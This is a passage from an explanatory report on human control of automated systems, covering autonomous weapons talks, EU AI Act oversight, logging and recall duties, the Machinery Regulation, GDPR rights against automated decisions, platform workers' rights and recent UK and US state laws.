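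### Speed and precision

The case for letting weapons fire without human approval is strongest in defence against missiles. If a ship's radar detects a missile 14 kilometres away flying at 700 metres per second, the crew has 20 seconds before it hits. In that time, someone would have to notice the alarm, rule out a friendly aircraft and approve the shot, and the gun would still need time to fire. Waiting for approval could kill everyone on board.

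People can make the important decision earlier in such a case. The captain can switch on automatic defence in open water, restrict it to objects with the speed and path of a missile, and turn it off when civilian aircraft are near. The gun targets objects rather than people, and the captain can foresee fairly well what it will shoot at. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the others.

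This answer works less well once both sides use fast weapons on land. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Commanders then have a reason to extend the automatic mode from missiles to vehicles, and from ten minutes to a whole day. An international agreement is meant to address this pressure, because a country can more easily accept a slower weapon if its enemies accept the same limit.

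Supporters also claim that autonomous weapons could be more precise than soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry. If this were true, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. But hitting a target accurately is different from choosing the right one. A person can choose the target and leave the guidance to a machine, so much of the gain in precision does not depend on letting the machine choose the target.

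The choice involves more than recognising an object. The laws of war require people to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A program might recognise a rifle in 99 of 100 images and still be unable to tell whether the man holding it is surrendering. Data also do not establish how many civilian deaths a military advantage can justify. Huq usually prefers machine decisions but excludes morally charged judgements like this one.

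People also make these judgements badly, so poor performance by machines is not a complete argument for human control. But errors by machines can spread further. A soldier who mistakes farm tools for weapons affects one patrol, while 1,000 drones running the same software may all repeat the mistake before anyone identifies the cause. The UN human rights office raised the separate concern of accountability before the 2026 conference. It also warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly get hold of weapons that target people unless states prohibit them.

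### The 2026 review conference

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, the group of experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding.

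Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 states supported binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine, where both sides in the war rely heavily on drones, among the countries that supported or were open to such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

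The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russian objections to the procedure also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings. After talks that ran past 4 am on 21 November, the delegates settled on two more years of work. The experts are to develop an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

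Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. The mandate commits states to drafting an instrument, which earlier discussions had not achieved. But the states that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028, and until then armies may use autonomous weapons as far as existing law allows.

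### Many small mistakes

Rules based on irreversibility focus human attention on the most serious individual decisions, so they can miss a program that makes a great many small mistakes. Suppose an agency's program sends a million benefit notices a year and 4 per cent are wrong. Each wrong notice takes $60 from someone until the agency corrects it, and that person spends three hours on phone calls and forms. In a year, the program wrongly takes $2.4 million from 40,000 people and 120,000 hours of their time, or about 60 years of full-time work.

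There is no formula for deciding whether those losses are worse than one wrongful deportation. The program still does serious harm, but UNESCO's clause on irreversible effects would not apply to it because every notice is reversible. Article 7 of the AI Act comes closer to covering it because the Commission must consider how many people a system can affect. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat mentions large numbers of clients as a reason for a department to review its assessment more often, but having many clients does not by itself raise the system's level.

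Small harms can also become serious for some people. A person with savings can wait for $60, but someone without savings may miss a bill, pay a late fee and lose their electricity. A questionnaire about the typical effect of a decision will not reveal these cases, particularly if the same few people receive wrong notices month after month.

If a human had to make every decision, at five minutes per notice, officials would spend more than 83,000 hours a year, mostly on notices that were already correct. If they caught half of the mistakes, they would save the recipients only 60,000 hours. Checking a random sample of 2,000 notices would take about 167 hours and should reveal around 80 mistakes, enough to show that something is wrong and to justify stopping the program.

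The people who check the sample have to know what makes a notice correct. If the program applies the law incorrectly and they make the same mistake, as the Australian agencies did, a larger sample will not help.

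## What do EU laws require designers to build in?

The European Parliament asked in 2017 for machines that people could check, trace and stop. The EU has since written several of these requests into product law, mainly the AI Act of 2024 and the Machinery Regulation of 2023. Companies will have to meet them before selling certain systems. As of December 2026, most of these requirements do not yet apply. The Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow in December 2027 and August 2028.

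The AI Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as an organisation or person that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is one that uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

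A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is part of a product that needs strict safety checks. It must also count as AI, which means it infers from its input how to produce an output. The Act would probably not cover a program that only carries out rules written by people, like the one that cancelled welfare payments in Australia, however much harm it did.

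### The five abilities in Article 14

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, describe ones for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For example, the provider of a loan program could make it block every refusal until a bank officer has opened the file, or leave the program unchanged and tell the bank to have its officers open the files. The second option is cheaper, but it works only if the bank follows the advice.

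The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things. The first is to understand its relevant capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. They don't need to know how the model calculates its results. For example, a nurse who knows that a hospital's triage program was tested only on adults can question its advice about a child without knowing any statistics.

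Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason to doubt it. This is an odd requirement for a product, because awareness is a state of mind. A provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, but staff would soon stop reading it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when overseers recognise automation bias, understand a system's limits sufficiently or provide "effective" oversight.

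The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. Suppose a loan program gives an applicant a risk score of 70. If the score ranks applicants, this applicant is riskier than 70 per cent of the others, but may still have only a 6 per cent chance of failing to repay. An officer who reads the score as a 70 per cent chance of failing to repay will refuse a fairly safe borrower.

Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Australian officials lacked this power over penalties. Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

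The stop function has to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", a more careful requirement than the kill switch in Parliament's 2017 charter. If a robot arm is holding an engine above a mechanic, cutting its power could make it drop the engine. A safe stop would lock the arm in place. For a program halfway through paying 10,000 pensions, a safe stop might mean finishing the current batch and recording who has not yet been paid.

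The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and providers usually judge for themselves what this means. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that, among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. The maker of a job-application filter therefore assesses its own product, much as Canadian departments score their own systems.

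### Two people for one match

Remote biometric identification systems compare people's faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. They are the only systems for which Article 14 requires human approval before the deployer acts. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match first.

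A second check helps most when the two checkers make different mistakes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm about 10 of the false matches. If the same blurred photographs mislead them both, the number could be close to 100. The requirement to check separately prevents one person from copying the other, but it doesn't prevent mistakes caused by poor photographs.

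The rule also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. It does not apply in these fields if two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

The European Commission's *Article 26* provides a weaker safeguard when police run the search on recorded material instead of live images. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. A detective with a match and one other piece of evidence could satisfy this rule without a second person's approval.

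### Logs, instructions and recalls

Overseers need records, information about the system and a way to deal with faulty products. The European Commission's *Article 12*, *Article 13* and *Article 20* cover these respectively.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor the system after its sale. The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the match. This list doesn't include inputs that produced no match, so a log may contain nothing about a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise.

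For other systems, the provider has more freedom over what to log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs usually focus on inputs, outputs, times and errors, while many serious failures come from unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised. A log might show that a program gave an applicant 41 points and that the employer rejected her a minute later, but not whether anyone had read her application. The appliedAI Institute advises organisations to record users' changes as well, which would at least show how often people correct the machine.

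Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer. Six months would be too short for welfare payments. Reviewers in Australia had to reconstruct decisions up to three years old, and most of the relevant logs would have been gone if they had been kept for only six months.

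The instructions for use are the AI Act's main tool for telling deployers how a system works. Under Article 13, they must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may endanger people's health, safety or rights. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Where appropriate, they should cover how well the system works for particular groups of people. A deployer can use this information to decide where its staff should look most closely.

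If a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Withdrawal keeps copies still in the supply chain from reaching customers. A recall concerns copies that customers already have and can mean returning them, taking them out of service or disabling them. A provider that runs its program on its own servers could disable it within minutes, whereas robots in 200 warehouses might need a visit from an engineer.

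### Who oversees the system?

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In Poland's employment service, heavy workloads and some managers discouraged advisers from correcting an algorithm, so the service would have fallen short on support and authority.

The article does not set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per overseer, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often assume an organisational chart is enough to document oversight. A chart can show that Maria is responsible for a system, but not that she has been trained, has three hours a day for the job or has a manager who accepts her corrections.

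The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty, which had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Overseers of high-risk systems still need the competence that Article 26 requires, but a colleague who only passes on the system's results may know much less.

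### A filter for job applications

Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applications, and a logistics firm uses it to choose 300 of 3,000 applicants to interview for 60 jobs. Once the rules apply, the two companies will have the following duties.

| Matter | The software company (provider) | The logistics firm (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Test the filter and state its accuracy and known risks in the instructions | Follow the instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure they are relevant and representative |
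| Oversight | Build in or describe ways to understand, override and stop the filter | Assign trained recruiters with authority and support |
| Records | Design automatic logs and keep those it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Give its contact details and explain how to read the scores | Tell applicants that it uses the filter |
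| Faults | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the filter and tell customers | Monitor the filter, and if it may present a risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities |

If the firm also scored its own employees for promotion, it would have to inform them and their representatives before it started.

Under these rules, the firm could reject the other 2,700 applicants without anyone reading their applications, though data protection law may prevent this. A recruiter must be able to override a low score, but Article 14 does not require her to look for scores that she should override. Reading each rejected application for two minutes would take 90 hours, but reading a random sample of 200 would take under seven.

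Suppose the filter wrongly marks down people who took time off to care for a relative. The firm rejects them in January, and the software company discovers the fault in September. The company has to correct the filter and tell the firm. Neither Article 20 nor Article 26 requires the firm to reconsider the people it rejected, and the firm may already have deleted the logs that would identify them.

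### Intervening is not the same as deciding

The AI Act gives overseers the power to overrule a system and the power to stop it, which are two of the four powers that make up human control. It requires human approval only in special cases, such as a biometric match. Otherwise, a high-risk system may make the final decision itself, as long as someone can step in.

The EU AI Act has no general requirement that a system's effects be reversible. Article 14 mentions the power to "reverse the output", but reversing an output does not always undo its effects. If a hiring system rejects an applicant, a recruiter can change the rejection into an invitation while jobs are still open. After the firm has filled them, she can still correct the applicant's score, but the applicant will not get one of those jobs.

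A few rules require someone to reverse an action. Police running a targeted search for a suspect in recorded material must usually get authorisation from a judge or a similar authority, in advance or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, Article 26 requires police to stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it, though officers will still remember whom the system identified.

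A duty to make everything reversible would prohibit many useful systems, as it would have in robotics. An exam board, for example, cannot give back the year a student lost because of a wrong grade.

But lawmakers could have made the more modest demand that makers state which effects a deployer can undo, how quickly and at what cost. Article 13 does not include this in its list of required contents. The maker of the job filter could easily state that customers have 30 days to restore a rejected application. Customers could then wait that long before filling the last few jobs.

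### Robots and other machinery

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers products with moving parts, including most industrial robots. It largely excludes cars, aircraft, tractors, weapons and machines designed for the military or police. It applies from 20 January 2027. The EU corrected this date from 14 January, according to the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions.

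The regulation's Annex III contains three rules that resemble Parliament's 2017 requests. The first covers autonomous mobile machines, such as robots that carry crates around a warehouse. Where relevant, these need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the robot and remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. Before giving such a command, the supervisor must be able to see the area where the robot works, directly or through cameras. The robot must not be able to run when this function is off.

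This is human-on-the-loop oversight, and it is stricter than Article 14 in one respect, because the robot cannot operate without the link to its supervisor. The link doesn't guarantee that someone is always paying attention. One person may be responsible for 40 robots, and if two block a fire exit at once, the supervisor can deal with only one at a time.

Under another rule, machines that change their own behaviour by learning must record data about the safety decisions their software makes, and these data must be kept for a year. The record resembles the black box that Parliament wanted, but its only purpose is to let national authorities check, on a reasoned request, whether the machine meets the safety requirements. An injured worker who wants to know why the robot failed to stop has to find another legal way to see the record.

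Machines that learn must also stay within their defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. If a robot has learned to save time by cutting corners where people walk, engineers must be able to remove this habit, although the correction changes only the robot's future behaviour.

The regulation also requires the Commission to consider how severe and how reversible an injury would be when it revises the list of machines that need stricter checks before sale. A machine that can bruise a hand may therefore face less strict checks than one that can cut off a hand.

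### How the 2026 amendment treats machinery

A robot with high-risk AI would originally have had to meet both laws directly. The EU's amending regulation of July 2026 moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I, so only a few of the Act's articles still apply to it. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace accidents and diseases, says the move exempts machinery from the Act's technical obligations.

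In their place, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's design rules, including those on logs, instructions and human oversight. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

The Commission does not have to copy Article 26. A warehouse owner who buys a robot with AI safety software may therefore have no duty under either law to assign a trained overseer, while an employer who buys software to filter job applicants will have that duty. Workplace safety law still applies. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also lets member states set their own rules to protect people who install or use machines, as long as those rules don't require changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation.

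The amendment also changed what counts as a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that makes a warehouse robot stop for pedestrians clearly has a safety function, but software that finds the quickest route does not, because its purpose is efficiency. Even if the maker describes the route-finding software as a convenience, it could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, for instance by sending the robot down a staircase.

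### The new timetable

The original AI Act's requirements were due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as filtering job applications, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The amendment postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Separate transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine |
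| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with other product laws |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including employment, credit scoring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and the deadline for the new machinery requirements |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

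FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight, automatic logging and technical documentation among the obligations delayed until December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Until then, an employer can use software to filter job applicants without having anyone oversee it and not breach the AI Act, but must still obey data protection and equality law.

The gap will last longer for systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a filter before 2 December 2027, later copies of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design does not change significantly. Deployers are exempt too, so if a company sold its first copy in November 2027 and another 5,000 in 2029, none of the private employers who bought one would have to assign an overseer under the Act. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities but has no end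 date for private users.

This rule gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements afterwards. A provider that redesigned its filter to make scores easier to override might have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while a competitor with an older, less controllable product would not. But many AI products change quickly, so the exemption may end sooner in practice than the law requires.

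### Late standards and guidelines

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a stop button must work or how many mistakes an overseer may miss. Lawmakers left such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been working on a standard for logging, transparency and human oversight.

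When the EU adopted the amendment in July 2026, it gave the late standards as a main reason for the delay. National authorities were late as well. Once the AI Act's standards exist, makers of machinery can rely on them until there are separate standards for AI in machines.

The European Commission's guidance was also incomplete. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in July 2026 that guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft. The Commission has adopted guidelines on the transparency duties that began in August 2026, but these don't explain how to design human oversight. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the rules on oversight and logs. The amendment sets a deadline for only one related set of guidelines, on combining the Act with other product laws.

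National bodies have filled part of the gap. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on human oversight under Article 14, which helps Spanish companies that have to start designing now. But if other countries publish different advice, a provider might need one design for Spain and another for Poland, which a single EU regulation is supposed to prevent.

### Cost and delay

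Companies argued that they could not sensibly comply with rules whose details were missing. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the EU in an open letter to pause the main obligations for two years. The EU accepted much of this argument a year later. In its amending regulation, it said that compliance was a heavier burden than expected and that keeping the original date could significantly increase costs.

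A provider that designs its logs in 2026 may discover in 2027 that the standard requires different data. It would then have to change the software, test it again and rewrite the instructions. A large manufacturer can absorb the cost more easily than a firm with 12 employees. The recitals that justify the delay give no estimate of these costs, so it is hard to tell how much money the extra 16 months will save.

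Civil society groups replied that simplification was a pretext for weaker protection. In November 2025, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of fundamental rights. The delay leaves people who apply for jobs or loans in 2027 with less protection from the systems that assess them, which are already in use. It also puts companies that spent money to be ready on time at a disadvantage to those that did not prepare.

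The amendment may leave the level of protection intact once the rules apply, as its preamble claims, but an applicant whom a faulty filter rejects before then has less protection than the original Act would have given her.

The companies' argument is convincing for duties that depend on technical detail, such as the format of logs or tests of a stop function, but much weaker for the rest. An employer does not need a European standard to tell applicants that it uses a filter, choose a trained recruiter who may overrule the filter, or keep the filter's logs for six months. Lawmakers could have kept the August 2026 date for these duties and postponed only those that needed standards.

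## What can a person do about an automated decision already made?

The AI Act's rules on design and oversight are mostly duties that companies owe to regulators. An applicant rejected by a faulty job filter, however, has to find out that the firm used a program, learn why it marked her down, get a person to look again, obtain a new decision and, if the job is gone, recover her loss. Each step depends on the ones before it. In Europe, most of the rights to do these things come from data protection law, which is decades older than the AI Act.

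### A rule from 1978

The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of France's first data law, bans courts from using automated profiles to judge people. Public bodies and companies face a weaker rule. They may use such a profile to assess someone's behaviour, but not as the only basis for a decision. The law dates from 6 January 1978 and came fully into force on 1 January 1980, according to CNIL (2023), the regulator it created.

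The French law also let people learn and contest the data and reasoning behind an automated result used against them. They could demand that wrong, incomplete or out-of-date data be corrected. If the organisation disagreed, it usually had to prove that its data were right. If it had already passed the data on, it normally had to tell the recipients about the correction.

The rule for courts remains in the amended law as Article 47. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French government called it the main guarantee against a fully algorithmic justice system.

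The 1995 EU directive spread the weaker version, with "solely" in it, to all member states. It covered decisions that had significant effects and were based only on automated processing meant to evaluate things like creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, called this one of the directive's most innovative provisions and one of the hardest to interpret. Under the directive, a lender could let a program approve loans without further safeguards, because those customers got what they had asked for, but it needed suitable safeguards if the program also refused loans.

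The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Under its Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
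- the person has explicitly consented

Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let people reach a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since held that a national law relying on the second exception must guarantee the same rights. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

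*The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* compares the two texts and finds that Article 22 offers stronger protection on its face, but expresses doubts about the result. The exceptions are broad. An online lender can argue that it needs instant automated decisions to offer its contracts, and an insurer can ask every customer to tick a consent box. When an exception applies, Article 22 permits the automated decision but gives the customer a way to complain about it.

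### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some of it that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores. It would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, make the decisions.

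If the credit agency SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, it owed OQ no explanation of her score, and the lender could not explain the score either because it did not know how it was calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient.

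In the same judgment, the CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. An agency whose scores decide applications must therefore fit one of the three exceptions from the start.

Whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on what the agency's customers do with it. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another has staff read these applicants' bank statements and refuses 60. The score is probably a decision at the first bank but may be only evidence at the second, even though SCHUFA did the same work for both. The court did not specify what percentage of refusals would make a score a decision. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses its scores.

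The CJEU also didn't decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether an exception applied and whether the agency met the GDPR's other requirements. A German statute on scoring might provide an exception, but the referring court doubted that it qualified, because it regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

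The same reasoning applies outside credit. If recruiters almost always follow the ranking from software that screens job applicants, the ranking could count as the decision, even though a recruiter signs the rejection letters.

### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of a person's own result or only a general description of the system. The word "explanation" appears in one of the GDPR's recitals but not in Article 22.

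A dispute over a mobile phone contract in Austria settled much of what a person can do about an automated decision already made. The operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good.

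The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK was given for each factor and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's press release on its judgment, explains that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

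For example, the company might tell a customer that she scored 480, that the operator requires at least 500, and that two more years at her address would have earned her 30 points. If she has in fact lived there for ten years, she can see the mistake and prove it, which a page of equations would not have helped her do.

But an explanation like this shows the customer only that her address history matters, not whether the rule disadvantages recent immigrants or predicts missed payments at all.

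The CJEU also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Member states may not exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a rule, as Austrian law did. A company can therefore no longer withhold information simply by citing trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did with OQ, but settling a dispute can take years. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that CK was entitled to better information, and the CJEU did not rule on what she should get until February 2025.

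Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

This right is broader than Article 22 in that it applies even when a person made the final decision. A recruiter who rejects an applicant after reading a low score must explain what part the score played. But the right is narrower in that it covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It also doesn't entitle anyone to a human reviewer or a new decision. Because the right depends on a system being high-risk, people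 may not be able to rely on it before the rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027.

The duty to explain also falls on the employer or bank, which may know little about how the program works. A recruiter can explain only what the software company has told her. OQ's position had this weakness, and the main protection against it is the instructions for use that Article 13 requires.

### Correcting the result and paying for the loss

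Correcting data and correcting a decision are separate steps. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. If a credit agency confused a customer with a cousin who is in debt, it must fix the record, but a bank that already refused her a loan doesn't have to offer it. She has to apply again or contest the refusal.

Article 82 entitles people to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that the person must show actual damage as well as a breach, though the damage need not be serious. The loss is easy to calculate when a wrong score led to a higher interest rate. A customer who paid €400 more over the life of a loan can claim €400.

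Lost opportunities are harder to value. If a firm interviews 300 people for 60 jobs, each interviewee has, on average, a one-in-five chance of being hired. An applicant whom a faulty filter kept out of the interviews lost that chance, but she cannot show that she would have got a job. A court might award her a fifth of a year's wages or nothing, depending largely on national law. Unless she has lost a lot of money, a lawyer may cost more than she could win.

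### Workers suspended by an app

The Platform Work Directive (EU) 2024/2831 contains the most complete set of these rights in EU law. It covers people who work through companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose apps may assign their jobs, set their pay, monitor their ratings and lock them out of their accounts.

Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that does comparable damage, which is a firmer rule than any the EU AI Act sets for ordinary employers. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, discuss it with a contact person and request a review. The platform must answer that request within two weeks.

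If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, including changing the system or no longer using it, if appropriate. This is close to the redress that the European Parliament called for in 2020, but it goes further by requiring the platform to address the fault behind a person's complaint.

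Suppose a courier earns €600 a week, and the platform he works for suspends him because its software wrongly flagged a flat phone battery as fraud. The platform accepts his complaint and restores his account after two weeks, but he has lost €1,200. The directive requires compensation where rectification is not possible, so the platform may argue that restoring the account was rectification and that it owes him nothing more. National lawmakers can prevent this dispute by stating that rectification includes paying lost earnings.

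The directive also presumes that people are employees if the facts show that a platform directs and controls them. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), those facts include the use of automated monitoring and decision-making, regardless of the contract's terms. Close management by an app is therefore evidence that people are employees, who get sick pay and protection against unfair dismissal.

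Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), which relays a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted three countries that were ready and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

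The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. The European Commission estimates that 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. For now, most of them must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and ordinary labour law.

The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late in putting a directive into national law, and the court can fine them. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay with a directive on whistleblowers. The money goes to the EU budget, not to the workers who went without protection.

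Laws that are passed late may also be weak. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reported that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute found the delay unsurprising in countries with recent or coming elections, such as Denmark and Spain. She was more worried about Czechia, where she saw a serious risk that the government would use the directive to reduce protection in other parts of labour law.

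### Britain, Colorado and California

Elsewhere, lawmakers have recently loosened the rule against automated decisions or written narrower rules. The laws differ most in how much the machine has to contribute to a decision before people have any rights.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can get | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing | Protection from the decision, or a human reviewer if an exception applies | May 2018 |
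| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No human was meaningfully involved | Information, a chance to respond, a human reviewer | February 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The output materially influenced the decision | Reasons within 30 days, correction of data, a human reviewer | January 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | The employer relied solely or primarily on the output to discipline or dismiss | A human check before the decision, then a notice and a description of the data | July 2027 |

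Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has now replaced Article 22. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to make significant decisions about people by machine alone, but they must provide the safeguards in the table. The old restriction remains for decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender can therefore automate all its refusals, tell applicants that it has done so and leave it to them to complain.

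In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction, which Parliament and the member states have to approve. It would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a customer refused a loan by a bank's program can argue that the program was not necessary because a loan officer could have decided. That argument would fail under the proposal, but she could still ask for a loan officer to review the refusal.

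In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 act on high-risk AI systems before the act had taken effect. The act would have required companies to assess the systems' effects, run governance programs and disclose how they guarded against discrimination, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement*. The new law relies mainly on steps taken before and after each decision. Companies must tell people that they use an automated tool and, after a refusal or dismissal, explain its role in plain language. Anyone who reviews the decision must be trained and have authority to override it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

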